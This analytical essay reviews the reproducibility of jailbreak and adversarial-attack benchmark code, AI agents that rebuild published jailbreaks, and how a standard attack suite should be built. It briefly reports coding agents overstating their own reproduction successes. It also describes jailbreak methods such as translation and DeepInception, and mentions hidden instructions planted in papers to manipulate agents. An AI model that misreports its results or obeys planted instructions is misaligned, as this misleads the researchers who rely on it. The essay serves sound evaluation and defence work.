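Chu and colleagues describe the 39% as a share of repositories and say the other 61% need modifications, but the 61% includes the seven papers with no code. The code ran unchanged for half of the 24 papers that had it, and eventually ran for 21. That is a much higher share than in the Florida group's first audit, where just over two in five artifacts ran, but those testers stopped after an hour.

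Getting an example to finish running took about two hours on average. Chu and colleagues also surveyed 42 researchers in the field, and 32 said they would spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository was usable. Many users would presumably have given up on code that this study counts as working.

Five papers (16%) had a flawless installation guide. Another 14 had guides with errors, four had guides that worked but left out version numbers, and one had no useful guide. The most common problems were mismatched package versions and file paths that didn't exist on the user's machine.

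Most of the papers discussed ethics, but only two of the repositories (6% of the papers) included ethical guidance. JailbreakBench's public artifacts included 1,803 answers from attacked models, 940 of them marked as successful jailbreaks, and carried no warning about their content. A warning would be easy to add, but it would hardly stop anyone who wanted to misuse the answers.

Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in code quality over time. However, they divided the papers into half-year periods containing 2, 9, 16 and 3 papers, so the test could have detected only a very large change.

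### One library update and two different repairs

A Python program usually comes with a list of the packages it needs. If the author pins a package to an exact version in that list, every user gets that version. Otherwise, the installer normally fetches the newest version.

Of the 27 benchmark repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, which sends prompts to a model and returns its answers. Version 1.0 of the library replaced the command `openai.ChatCompletion.create` with `client.chat.completions.create`. Four repositories used the old command without pinning the library's version, so a new user would install the latest version and get an error when the program first tried to contact the model. Two more mixed old and new commands, so no single version of the library could run all their code.

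One of the two testers fixed these problems by following OpenAI's migration guide and rewriting the commands. The other kept the old commands and either added code to translate them or changed the library's internals while the program was running. Both methods worked, but if a paper named only the benchmark it used, readers couldn't tell which repair the researchers had made.

Such repairs could affect a score, as in this invented example. A benchmark sends 500 prompts, and the company's server temporarily rejects 50 of them because too many arrived at once. The original code catches this error by name and tries again, but the new library has renamed the error. One user updates the name, the retries work, and the model gives 200 harmful answers, an attack success rate of 40%. Another user makes the program record a blank answer after any error. The judge counts blanks as safe, so if the 50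 rejected prompts were typical, the success rate falls to 36%.

Chu and colleagues did not measure whether their testers' repairs changed any scores. They cite a user's report that the same prompt and random seed gave different answers with different versions of the library. The concern is reasonable, given how much small software details mattered in the tests by Beyer's group, but the size of any effect on the scores is unknown.

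Unpinned packages are common elsewhere too. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) examined 380 repositories and found version constraints in only 21.6%.

### What the most-cited benchmarks had in common

Nobody keeps a record of which benchmarks researchers use, so Chu and colleagues relied on citations and GitHub stars. Their main measure was citation density, the average number of citations per day since a paper's release, excluding self-citations. Benchmark papers averaged 0.095, or about 35 citations a year, and other papers averaged 0.114, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

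Citation density was most strongly associated with author prominence. Across the 31 benchmarks, it had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the highest h-index among a paper's authors, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each. Prominent authors did not have significantly better code.

Papers whose code ran, with or without repairs, had a higher citation density than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004). When the two groups were compared separately, the difference was significant for papers whose code ran unchanged (p = 0.005) but not for papers whose code needed repairs.

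The study found no significant difference in citations between papers whose code ran unchanged and those whose code needed repairs, or between papers with working code and those with broken code. Only three papers had broken code, and the group without code seems to have contained just seven. The result may therefore mean only that papers with code get more citations than papers without it, not that researchers reward code that works immediately.

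Chu and colleagues also measured code quality and maintenance. Their tools included Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style and gives a score of up to 10. They counted commits and measured the code's complexity and how quickly its authors replied to reported problems. None of these measures correlated significantly with citations or stars.

However, this test could easily have missed a moderate link between better code and wider adoption. The study compared eight measures of quality and maintenance with five measures of adoption, and used a strict correction for multiple comparisons. If the correction covered all 40 pairs, a correlation among 27 repositories would have needed to be roughly 0.6 to be significant. One exploratory regression linked more coding errors with more citations, but Chu and colleagues warn that it used too few papers to be reliable.

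Pylint also doesn't check whether an attack is correct, so the invented attack DriftStep could get a perfect score despite its projection error. Users who ignore such scores may be sensible. To learn whether users prefer benchmarks with correct code, someone would first have to check all the benchmarks for bugs.

### What else could explain the citations

Well-known researchers may get more attention for the same work, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. They may also choose better questions, or have the money to test more models. Chu and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no independent measure of how good each benchmark was.

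The link between working code and citations is just as hard to interpret. Researchers may be more likely to use and cite a benchmark if its code works, or careful groups may produce both better papers and better code. Popularity may also improve the code, because a benchmark with many users gets more bug reports. The testers tried the repositories some time after release, when authors could already have fixed early problems.

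Citations and stars are also imperfect signs of use. Researchers may cite a benchmark only to mention that it exists, and Owotogbe and colleagues point out that stars show interest but not use. In the survey by Chu and colleagues, 20 of the 42 respondents said better code made them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it made no difference. This is consistent with better code bringing a modest reward in citations, although people don't always know why they cite things.

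### Do papers with code get more citations?

Larger studies have found a similar pattern. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) examined papers from 2021 to 2025 at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences. Papers with official public code averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without any. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) found that the most-cited 1% of papers at NeurIPS, one of the five conferences, consistently came with code.

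Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, asked whether papers also gain from having results that others can replicate. Among the machine-learning papers from his earlier reimplementation study, those he had managed to replicate received citations at a higher rate, and so did those with public code. The sample was not random, since he had chosen many of the papers out of personal interest. An earlier study had concluded that in psychology, economics and social science, work that fails to replicate gets more citations. Raff reanalysed the data and found no relationship between replication and citations in those fields, but a positive one in medicine.

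Average citation counts can also mislead because a few papers receive a large share of all citations. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, found no robust citation advantage for openness after excluding a few exceptionally popular papers on processing Portuguese.

Academia does seem to give some reward for usable tools. At least in machine learning, papers that share code usually have more citations. If sharing code is what earns those citations, authors can get most of the reward by releasing code that works once, without maintaining it.

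It is also unclear how much the prospect of more citations leads authors to share code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with code fell in 2025 at all five conferences. Late uploads may explain some of that drop, because they collected citation data in January 2026, only weeks after NeurIPS 2025, and some authors upload their code late. But at CVPR and ICLR, the decline began in 2023. Authors may doubt that sharing code will bring more citations, or they may care more about the work it takes now than about citations that arrive years later.

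### The incentive argument, step by step

The usual explanation for neglected research code is that conferences select papers for new ideas, so authors working towards a deadline spend their time on the idea and release whatever code they have. The student who wrote the code then leaves, and anyone who repairs it gets little credit because later users cite the paper that introduced the method. The evidence for some of these steps is much better than for others.

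According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, NeurIPS, ICLR, CVPR and ICCV all encourage authors to submit code but do not require reviewers to read it. These rules do not show how much reviewers care about code. In *MLRC 2026*, the organisers of a NeurIPS replication programme acknowledge that replication studies are "not easily rewarded by the ML community's standard metric of novelty". A 2024 review by Raff and colleagues found very few papers on incentives for rigour.

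The evidence about deadlines is mixed. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, concede that skipping tests and documentation gets papers out faster and gives a group a competitive advantage. They also searched the repositories linked from papers at major conferences for files that indicate good practice. For ICML 2024, with 1,008 repositories, they found:

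| Sign of good practice | Share of repositories |
|---|---|
| A README, which introduces the project | 95% |
| A licence, which lets others reuse the code | About 50% |
| A standard file listing the required packages | 39% |
| Files that let others install the code as a package | About 25% |

Signs of automated testing were rare. The search looked only for particular file names, so it missed projects that listed their requirements elsewhere. It also collected all the GitHub links in each paper, which could include other people's software.

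Lack of time can't fully explain the third row, because a single command creates the file. Habit and lack of training seem at least as likely. NeurIPS had published guidelines asking authors to include the file, but its papers did no better than those at ICML or ICLR. Asking for the file without checking that it's there therefore seems to achieve little.

The evidence that code suffers when students leave is indirect. Hicsonmez and colleagues list a developer's departure among the common reasons for not releasing code, but they base this on their own experience. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 18,000 scientific software projects. Newer projects with academic participants had shorter lives, as one would expect if students kept leaving. But the study didn't track who left or why, and scientific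 projects outlasted similar non-scientific ones. The non-scientific projects also depend on volunteers who can leave at any time, so academia may not be unusually bad at maintaining software. The study aimed to cover software meant to last, so its findings are less informative about code written for a single paper.

The last step, that citations go to the first paper and not to whoever repairs the code, has the least support. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted how often repositories acknowledged earlier ones, and the most popular 20% received 81.5% of the acknowledgements. Credit is therefore concentrated, but the popular repositories could include carefully maintained libraries as well as original releases. Researchers could test this step better by checking whether people cited the corrected version of an attack's faulty code after it appeared.

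Chu and colleagues add that the people who suffer from poor code have little power to change it. They are often early-career researchers, who spend hours debugging but don't decide which papers get published. Suppose an author saves one minute by not pinning a package version, and 50 users each lose half an hour as a result. The users lose 25 hours in total, with no consequence for the author.

Some explanations don't involve incentives. Libraries for language models change so quickly that even conscientious authors struggle to keep up, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. Messy code may also be good enough for its original purpose. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers. They succeeded at least partly with six of the seven that shared both code and data, but with only five of the 15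 that shared data alone. The quality of the code's documentation made no apparent difference, but this finding is weak because they recorded poor documentation of code as a problem only once.

### The case for better engineering

Wolter and Veeramacheneni argue that researchers should write better software for their own benefit, even if nobody rewards them for it. Groups often work on related problems for years, so well-tested code saves time on later papers. New members have to reproduce what earlier ones did, and if nobody recorded the software versions, they have to guess them. If projects install shared code as a package instead of each keeping a copy, a group can fix a bug once for all of them.

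Wolter and Veeramacheneni acknowledge that tests involving neural network training can be slow and expensive, that the correct output is often unclear, and that strict requirements might discourage some authors from releasing code. They therefore recommend concentrating tests on the code that prepares the data, since the code that computes gradients usually comes from a well-tested library.

Researchers who develop a new attack would need to test more than that, because the attack itself is new code. Some of its properties are easy to check. For example, an automated test that ran DriftStep on a tiny model and measured the perturbation would reveal DriftStep's error in seconds.

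Wolter and Veeramacheneni's data show how rare these practices are, but not how much they help. They did not run the code they found, so they couldn't compare projects with tests to projects without them.

### Attempts to change the rewards

Software papers, such as those for CleverHans, Foolbox and ART, give users something to cite. But such a paper credits the people involved when it appeared, and somebody who spends the next five years fixing bugs gets no credit unless the team writes another.

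Some conferences now invite papers about evaluation tools. NeurIPS has an Evaluations & Datasets track, and RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, accepts papers that present open-source evaluation software. These tracks let researchers build careers on tools as well as on new methods. They still reward releasing a tool more than maintaining it, as do the badges from artifact evaluation committees.

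Other programmes reward people who check existing work. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as a small community experiment in reproducing published results. University courses adopted it as an exercise, and one in Amsterdam built its curriculum around it. According to NeurIPS, the organisers increased the rewards over time, first offering publication in a journal for replications, then in the better-known *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and in 2025 adding a conference at Princeton. The challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

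NeurIPS welcomes both failed and successful replications in its reproducibility track, along with tools that make replication easier. But the track offers less than a normal NeurIPS publication. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires TMLR acceptance first, and the papers do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Authors get a journal article and the chance to present it to a large audience.

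The rules also exclude much of the work that attack code needs. Submissions must concern papers published since 2025 in leading machine-learning conferences or journals. Someone who found an error in the original code for PGD or HarmBench could not submit it, because both papers are older than that, and submissions about papers from security conferences may not qualify either. USENIX Security's discontinued replication category could have accepted some of this work.

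ECIR, a conference on information retrieval, has a similar track. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* does not require the reproduction to succeed, but rules out authors repeating their own experiments. TMLR also awards a reproducibility certification, and in June 2026 it announced one for a paper on hidden backdoors in CLIP, a model that links images with text. So such work already gets some recognition in machine-learning security.

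Hicsonmez and colleagues propose instead that every author submit their experiment logs, the model outputs and the code that calculates the scores. A reviewer would check that these matched the paper, and the conference would publish the result. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, the check took about five minutes for a short script and up to an hour for a longer one.

Saved outputs would be much more useful for judging successful attacks than failed ones, because a reviewer could check a successful attack's images against the perturbation budget. Authors could also forge the files, as Hicsonmez and colleagues admit.

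Another approach is to make replication cheaper. In July and August 2026, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to test individual claims from that year's ICML papers with AI coding agents. The first 750 participants to sign up and apply could get $20 each in computing credit. An automated judge checked participants' published experiment records, and verified claims appeared on a public leaderboard.

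## Jailbreak Foundry: AI agents that rebuild attacks from papers

Coding agents can also turn a paper's description of an attack into a program that other people can run. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 30 jailbreaks this way, at an average of 28.2 minutes each. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. If agents can faithfully rebuild any attack in half an hour, it may hardly matter that its author stopped maintaining the code. However, the average difference in success rates is weak evidence that the rebuilt attacks are faithful.

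### From a paper to running code

A shared library of about 2,000 lines handles tasks common to most jailbreaks, such as sending prompts to a model, retrying failed requests and keeping logs. It also defines an interface that requires each attack to supply a function that turns a harmful request into a prompt, plus a list of its settings with their types and default values. Three AI agents plan, write and audit the code for each attack, and a common harness can then run all the attacks in the same way.

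For each paper, the system works through these steps:

1. It converts the paper to plain text and downloads the authors' code, if they released any that runs.
2. The planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper, including the appendices, and writes a detailed plan. The plan lists the steps in order, the exact wording of any templates, and every setting with its default value.
3. The coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) writes the attack from the plan and tests it on at least one request. This test only shows that the code runs without crashing.
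4. The auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the code with the plan line by line, without running it. If anything is missing or different, it sends a list of faults to the coder, which revises the code.
5. The coder and auditor repeat this until the auditor accepts the code or they reach a set number of audits.
6. The harness runs the attack in one of the paper's main settings, as far as possible with the same requests, target model and judge, and subtracts the published success rate from the new one.
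7. If the new rate is more than 10 points too low, another agent (Claude Code) gets one attempt to find and fix the cause. The system runs the attack again and keeps the new version unless it scores lower than the old one.

The plan takes priority in the audit, even over the authors' code, so if the planner misreads the paper, the coder can implement the mistake exactly and still pass. When Fang and colleagues used a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, as the planner, the success rate for GTA, one of the more complex attacks, fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner it was 94%, so a bad plan was worse than no plan, and the audit did not correct the problem.

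### An average that hides errors

The 30 attacks come from 26 papers, four of which contributed two variants each. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by −16 to +20 percentage points, with a mean absolute difference of 5.7 points. Eighteen were within five points of the published figure, and six were off by more than ten.

| What the agents had | Attacks | Mean difference |
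|---|---|---|
| The paper and official code | 22 | +2.0 points |
| The paper alone | 8 | −4.5 points |
| Both groups together | 30 | +0.26 points |

These averages are calculated from the published and rebuilt success rates because three of the differences printed beside them contain arithmetic errors. The overall average is close to zero partly because attacks rebuilt with code tended to succeed more often than published, while those rebuilt without it tended to succeed less often.

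An average like this can hide large errors, as an extreme example with two invented attacks, Heron and Otter, shows. Heron's paper reports a 50% success rate, but the rebuilt version reaches 80%. Otter's paper reports 90%, and its rebuilt version reaches only 60%. The mean difference is zero, even though both rebuilt versions are off by 30 points and Heron now appears stronger than Otter. The real errors were much smaller, as the 5.7-point figure shows, but a benchmark that ranks attacks or models needs accurate individual results.

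The repair pass also raises the average. It runs only when a rebuilt attack scores too low, so an attack that scores 20 points too high is not checked for faults. The pass ran on six attacks, improved five, and raised their mean difference from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without it, the overall mean would have been about −1.5 instead of +0.26.

Some of that improvement may be due to chance. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 80%, as published, and the harness tests it on 50 requests. It could score 68% by chance, which would trigger the repair pass. Even if the repair changed nothing, the next run would probably score closer to 80%, and the system would record a successful repair. To measure the effect of the repairs, Fang and colleagues would need to rerun the unrepaired versions too, and to examine attacks that scored too high as carefully as those that scored too low.

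The selection of papers raises a similar problem. Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two public lists of harmful requests, and left out attacks that need the model's gradients, such as GCG. They do not report how many papers qualified or whether the agents failed on any of them. If they had tried 40 attacks and dropped ten that scored 30 points too low on average, the mean difference for all 40 would have been −7.3 points. Nothing suggests that they did this, but readers need the number of attempts to judge the 30 successes.

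### What a matching success rate proves

A rebuilt attack can match the published success rate without working the same way. Half of the 30 published rates were above 90%, and almost any strong attack will score close to a rate that high. The comparison also depends on the judge, and judges often disagree. For three attacks, GPT-4o replaced the human graders used in the original papers.

Fang and colleagues tend to treat a higher success rate as a better reproduction, but a version that succeeds more often than the original can be a less faithful copy. The ReNeLLM paper reports a success rate of 58.9%, while the full system's version reached 72.4%. The rate fell to 58% when they removed the planner and to 56% when they removed the auditor. They count these as losses, although both results are much closer to the published figure. All five of the reduced systems they tried on ReNeLLM came closer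 to that figure than the full system did. Each was a single run, so this doesn't show that the agents work better without a planner, but it does show that the experiment measured the strength of the attacks more than their fidelity.

The same problem affects their test of how much official code helps. They rebuilt five attacks twice, once with the official code and once from the paper alone. The papers had reported a mean success rate of 77.0%. The rebuilt attacks averaged 66.5% without the code, about ten points too low, and 86.3% with it, about nine points too high. Fang and colleagues say the attack that most exceeded its published rate did so partly because its retries were more reliable. That improvement is useful, but it makes the rebuilt attack slightly different from the one in the paper.

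Jailbreak Foundry also reports checks other than success rates. The researchers compared four rebuilt attacks with the official code by hand, on eight points such as control flow and default settings, and passed all four. For a fifth, they ran both versions on three requests and got the same outcomes. These checks are better evidence of fidelity than the average, but they cover few of the attacks. The four attacks checked by hand all had official code, so the comparison provides no evidence about the eight that the agents rebuilt from papers alone.

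The published figure may itself be wrong. Suppose someone adapted the system to image attacks and gave it DriftStep, the invented attack whose code exceeds its perturbation budget. The paper reports a success rate of 60% (40% robust accuracy), but a correct version, rebuilt from the equations, achieves 46% (54% robust accuracy). The 14-point shortfall would trigger the repair pass. The repair agent would compare the new code with the original, find that the original starts its search differently, and copy the error. The success rate would rise to 60%, and the system would record an exact match with the paper.

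Papers often differ from their code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 papers with their repositories. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with retrievable code, and it found code for every traced result in only 8% of the papers. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 10% of them incorrect or trivial. When a paper and its code differ, an agent rebuilding an attack has to choose which one to follow, and trying to match the published number may lead it to choose the wrong one.

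Fang and colleagues ran all 30 rebuilt attacks under the same conditions on ten models, with one judge. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, looked very robust, with an average attack success rate of 9%, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time. A smaller collection of attacks might have missed that weakness. Half of the attacks never succeeded against this model, but these failures are harder to interpret because the model may have resisted the attacks or the rebuilt versions may be faulty.

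### How well agents reproduce other research

In broader tests, agents have done much worse. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the agents had to reproduce one result chosen in advance, to a set accuracy and within a set computing budget. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the code, data and trained models were all available, but the best rate fell to 15% when there was no code.

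Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing time budget on average, so lack of time was not the main obstacle. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents also judged their own work poorly, claiming 128 successes when a separate AI auditor confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes and had 10, while another claimed 19 and had 27.

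Several differences could explain why Jailbreak Foundry did so much better. Its attacks are small programs that need no training, and its library supplies much of the surrounding software. It also used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which Salunkhe and colleagues left out because of the cost. Finally, it had no pass mark. If a rebuilt attack had to come within five percentage points of the published rate, 18 of the 30 (60%) would pass.

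A fixed interface may also help. *ReproAgent* (2026) describes a system that keeps a written list of requirements and evidence throughout the work, much like Fang's planner. It scored 73.7 on a version of PaperBench, a test in which agents write code for machine-learning papers without seeing the authors' code. An earlier system, PaperCoder, scored 45.1. It is still a hypothesis that the list caused the improvement.

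Agents also reproduce single numbers more easily than whole papers. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested them on social-science results without the original code and found that all of them struggled to accurately reproduce complete tables and papers. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a model specifically for replication, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of their machine-learning tasks. Its reward depended on more than matching the original figure, because a judge also examined whether the experiment tested what the paper described. Comparing success rates does not check this.

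The largest trial was a challenge to reproduce ICML 2026 papers. According to a summary of the organisers' report by Abid, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. By comparison, the human-run reproducibility track at NeurIPS accepted 16 papers for 2026. The challenge's automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers it covered and counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

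These shares are hard to compare with other reproduction rates. Hugging Face (2026) gave partial credit for small-scale versions of an experiment. It also let participants claim a full reproduction after replacing a commercial model with a similar open one, as long as the model was not the paper's own contribution. That substitution is sensible for many papers, but a jailbreak's success rate can change greatly with the target model.

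The challenge exposed real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function that differed between a paper and its code. But human reviewers found that some of the supposed refutations were wrong, and 242 papers received conflicting results from independent teams. A reply to a post by ProCreations, a participant, identifies 405 claims that the same judge marked as both verified and falsified. For one mathematical claim, an agent tested the exact end of the stated range and found a counterexample. Another agent tested points inside the range, dismissed a miss near the end as slow convergence, and reported that the claim held. The judge graded each record on the evidence in it, so a "verified" label meant only that one agent's experiment supported the claim.

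### Whether rebuilding can replace maintenance

There is a good case that Jailbreak Foundry can help maintain attack code. Much of the upkeep consists of adapting the code to changes in other software, such as OpenAI's Python library. With Jailbreak Foundry, someone could update the shared library once and have the change apply to every attack. If that was not enough, agents could rewrite all 30 attacks in about 14 hours of running time. Fang and colleagues used agents from late 2025, and newer ones should do better.

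The rebuilt attacks also leave less code to maintain, with 9,549 lines compared with 22,714 in the original repositories, a reduction of 58%. Counting the shared library once lowers the reduction to 49%. Most of the reduction comes from dropping separate scripts for tasks such as evaluation and logging. In three attacks where Fang and colleagues compared only the core code, the new version was between 86% and 100% as long as the original.

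Rebuilding can be attempted even when there is no usable code to maintain, as was the case for seven of the 26 papers. When an agent working only from a paper's text gets the same result, that is also some evidence that the finding replicates, which rerunning the original script would not provide.

But the agents needed published success rates to check their work against, and that check may not remain possible. Most of the rates are for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI can change or withdraw. Once a target model is gone, nobody can repeat the comparison with the paper. An agent could still compare its version with trusted code on a model that remains available, but only if someone had kept that code working. In the test with five attacks, GTA's success rate was 48.6 points lower without the original code, which shows how much a paper's text can leave out.

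Each rebuild is also a new program. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes 12 runs on four papers. The agents met all 158 of their recorded targets, but repeated runs still differed in how closely they matched the original numbers. If ten laboratories each rebuild an attack, they may have ten different versions under one name. AttackBench showed that libraries written by people already have this problem, but the work needed to write each version used to limit how many there were.

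Someone also has to review this code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) warns that agents write code much faster than experts can audit it. In its tests, agents read 84% of the relevant existing code on the first task in a series but only 35% by the fifth. An agent that repeatedly updates an attack library could therefore add a second version of a function without noticing the first, and later fix a bug in only one of them. Fang and colleagues also point out that a paper or repository could contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agents.

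The evidence suggests that agents can take over much of the porting and repair of attacks, but that this makes a trusted reference more necessary. Researchers who may once have had to use the only existing implementation can now generate a new one in half an hour, so they need a way to tell whether it is correct, and matching the published success rate is too weak a test. The shared library also needs upkeep, because the agents do not change it and an error there could affect every attack. Fang and colleagues plan versioned releases, with regression tests to keep new results comparable with old ones.

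## What a standard attack suite and its upkeep would require

The requirements below for a trusted reference come from the failures described earlier. Even a suite that met all of them would be only a minimum test, as AutoAttack is.

### The attack

| Requirement | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| A written definition | Teams build different attacks under the same name |
| A reference implementation | When two versions disagree, nobody can tell which is wrong |
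| Return of the best point found | The code discards successes, as PGD did in four libraries |
| A counted query budget | An attack looks better because it used more computation |
| Fixed defaults | ART's APGD, with five starts instead of one, scores 26% against the original's 90.9% |

The definition should be complete enough for someone to rebuild the attack without seeing the code. Papers often fall short of this. When Fang and colleagues had agents rebuild a jailbreak called ISA, its success rate was 16 points below the published one, although the main logic already matched the original code. The researchers suspect that details such as message formatting and the limit on answer length caused the gap. The suite also needs a rule that the definition takes priority when it disagrees with the reference code, and that maintainers release corrected code under a new version number. Otherwise,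 an error like DriftStep's would become part of the standard.

An attack should return the best point it found even when it fails. Pintor and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example. This doesn't affect the success rate on that model, but researchers also test whether images made on one model fool another. An image that nearly fooled the first model might fool the second, and researchers can't test this if the attack returns only the original.

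The software should count queries at the model, as AttackBench does, and also record running time. In CIFAR-10 tests by Cinà and colleagues under the ℓ∞ norm, the original APGD made 23% fewer passes through the model than AdvLib's PGD but took 712 seconds, compared with 282 for PGD.

### Extra requirements for language models

A jailbreak suite also has to standardize the judge, the requests, the model version and the number of answers an attack may collect. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreaks on three open-weight models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results with three judges. The first counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions.

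| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception, a science-fiction template | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. They had no human labels for the other answers, so the experiment doesn't establish which judge is best overall.

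Freezing a judge means fixing its instructions, the model behind it, the scoring formula and the threshold. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods and uses the same underlying model wherever a method allows it, because accuracy can change with the model. The formula matters too. StrongREJECT rates an answer's specificity s and convincingness c from 1 to 5, and sets r to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise:

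$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

An answer rated 3 on both scales gets exactly 0.5, which is a failure if success requires more than 0.5. Someone who forgot to rescale the ratings and just divided their sum by ten would get 0.6 and record a success. Nguyen and colleagues note that the thesis reporting their scores left the rescaling out of its equation.

Even a frozen judge can be biased against one model, a problem that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) analyses. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 30% of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90% of those. It also wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless answers and 20% of the second's. The measured success rates are then 30.5% and 41%, although the models are equally safe. The suite's maintainers should therefore check a sample of each model's answers by hand and publish the judge's error rates for each model.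 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed 23 tools for testing AI systems. More than half of those that could run tests directly used an AI judge, but CSET found no discussion of the judges' reliability in any tool's documentation.

People should also check the requests before freezing them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that an earlier study's result was invalid because prompts labelled harmful were not really harmful. That study had found political activities to be the easiest category to jailbreak, with a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

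The number of answers each attack may collect from a model can change which attack ranks higher. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 32 points when it could collect up to 25 answers and DeepInception could collect only one. When each could collect at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. That change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

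Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the requests without a jailbreak. No request succeeded under any judge when the model answered each one once, but with 100 answers per request the success rate rose to 50% under the Qwen3 judge and 100% under the refusal-phrase judge, though some of the answers were incoherent. A suite should therefore repeat the unaltered request as many times as an attack may try, and credit the attack only with the increase in success rate over that baseline.

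The suite should record the chat template, the system message, the sampling settings and a checksum of the model's weights. Outsiders can't freeze a commercial model, so results on one should be dated and are a poor basis for checking code. When the maintainers replace an outdated judge, they should score the same saved answers with the old and new judges, so that readers can see how much of any change in scores comes from the judge.

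### Conformance tests

A conformance test checks whether a port (a version of an attack rewritten for other software) behaves like the reference. The first tests can use models simple enough to work out the right result by hand. For example, a linear classifier might have weights 3, −1 and 2 and choose its label by whether its score is positive. For an input with a score of 0.3, the smallest ℓ∞ change that flips the label is 0.3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.05, provided no input value is close to 0 or 1. A correct attack must therefore succeed at ε = 0.06 and fail at ε = 0.04. DriftStep can move twice as far as its budget allows, so it would flip the label at ε = 0.04 and fail the test within seconds.

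Another quick test uses a fake model that gives a wrong label only at the attack's third step. If the attack returns any point other than the one from that step, it has the last-step error. The suite can then run the indicators from Pintor and colleagues, who recommend running the two gradient checks on a few images first, because a problem there would make a full run useless.

The expensive test runs the port on a fixed, realistic model and compares its success rate with the reference's. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for language-model tests, and they apply equally to attacks. For a success rate p on n independent inputs, the standard error is

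$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With an expected rate of 60% and 1,000 inputs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. A correct port should land within about two standard errors of the expected rate 95% of the time, so a result more than 3 points from 60% in either direction deserves inspection. If the rate is too high, the port may be exceeding its budget.

That calculation treats the reference rate as exact. If it also comes from a sample of 1,000 different inputs, the two errors combine and the threshold rises to about 4.3 points.

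Running both versions on the same inputs is much better. Suppose the port fails on 30 inputs that the reference broke, and breaks ten that the reference missed. The port is 2 points worse, which neither threshold above would flag. But the two versions agree on the other 960 inputs, so only 40 contribute to the uncertainty:

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.03+0.01-(0.03-0.01)^2}{1000}}\approx 0.6\text{ points}$$

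The gap is now more than three standard errors, and the maintainers have 40 inputs to examine. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than separate samples can.

These formulas assume independent inputs, and jailbreak prompts often aren't independent. If a suite makes 1,000 prompts by wording 100 requests in ten ways, and all ten versions of a request succeed or fail together, it effectively has 100 independent inputs. The standard error for one rate is then 4.9 points instead of 1.5. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

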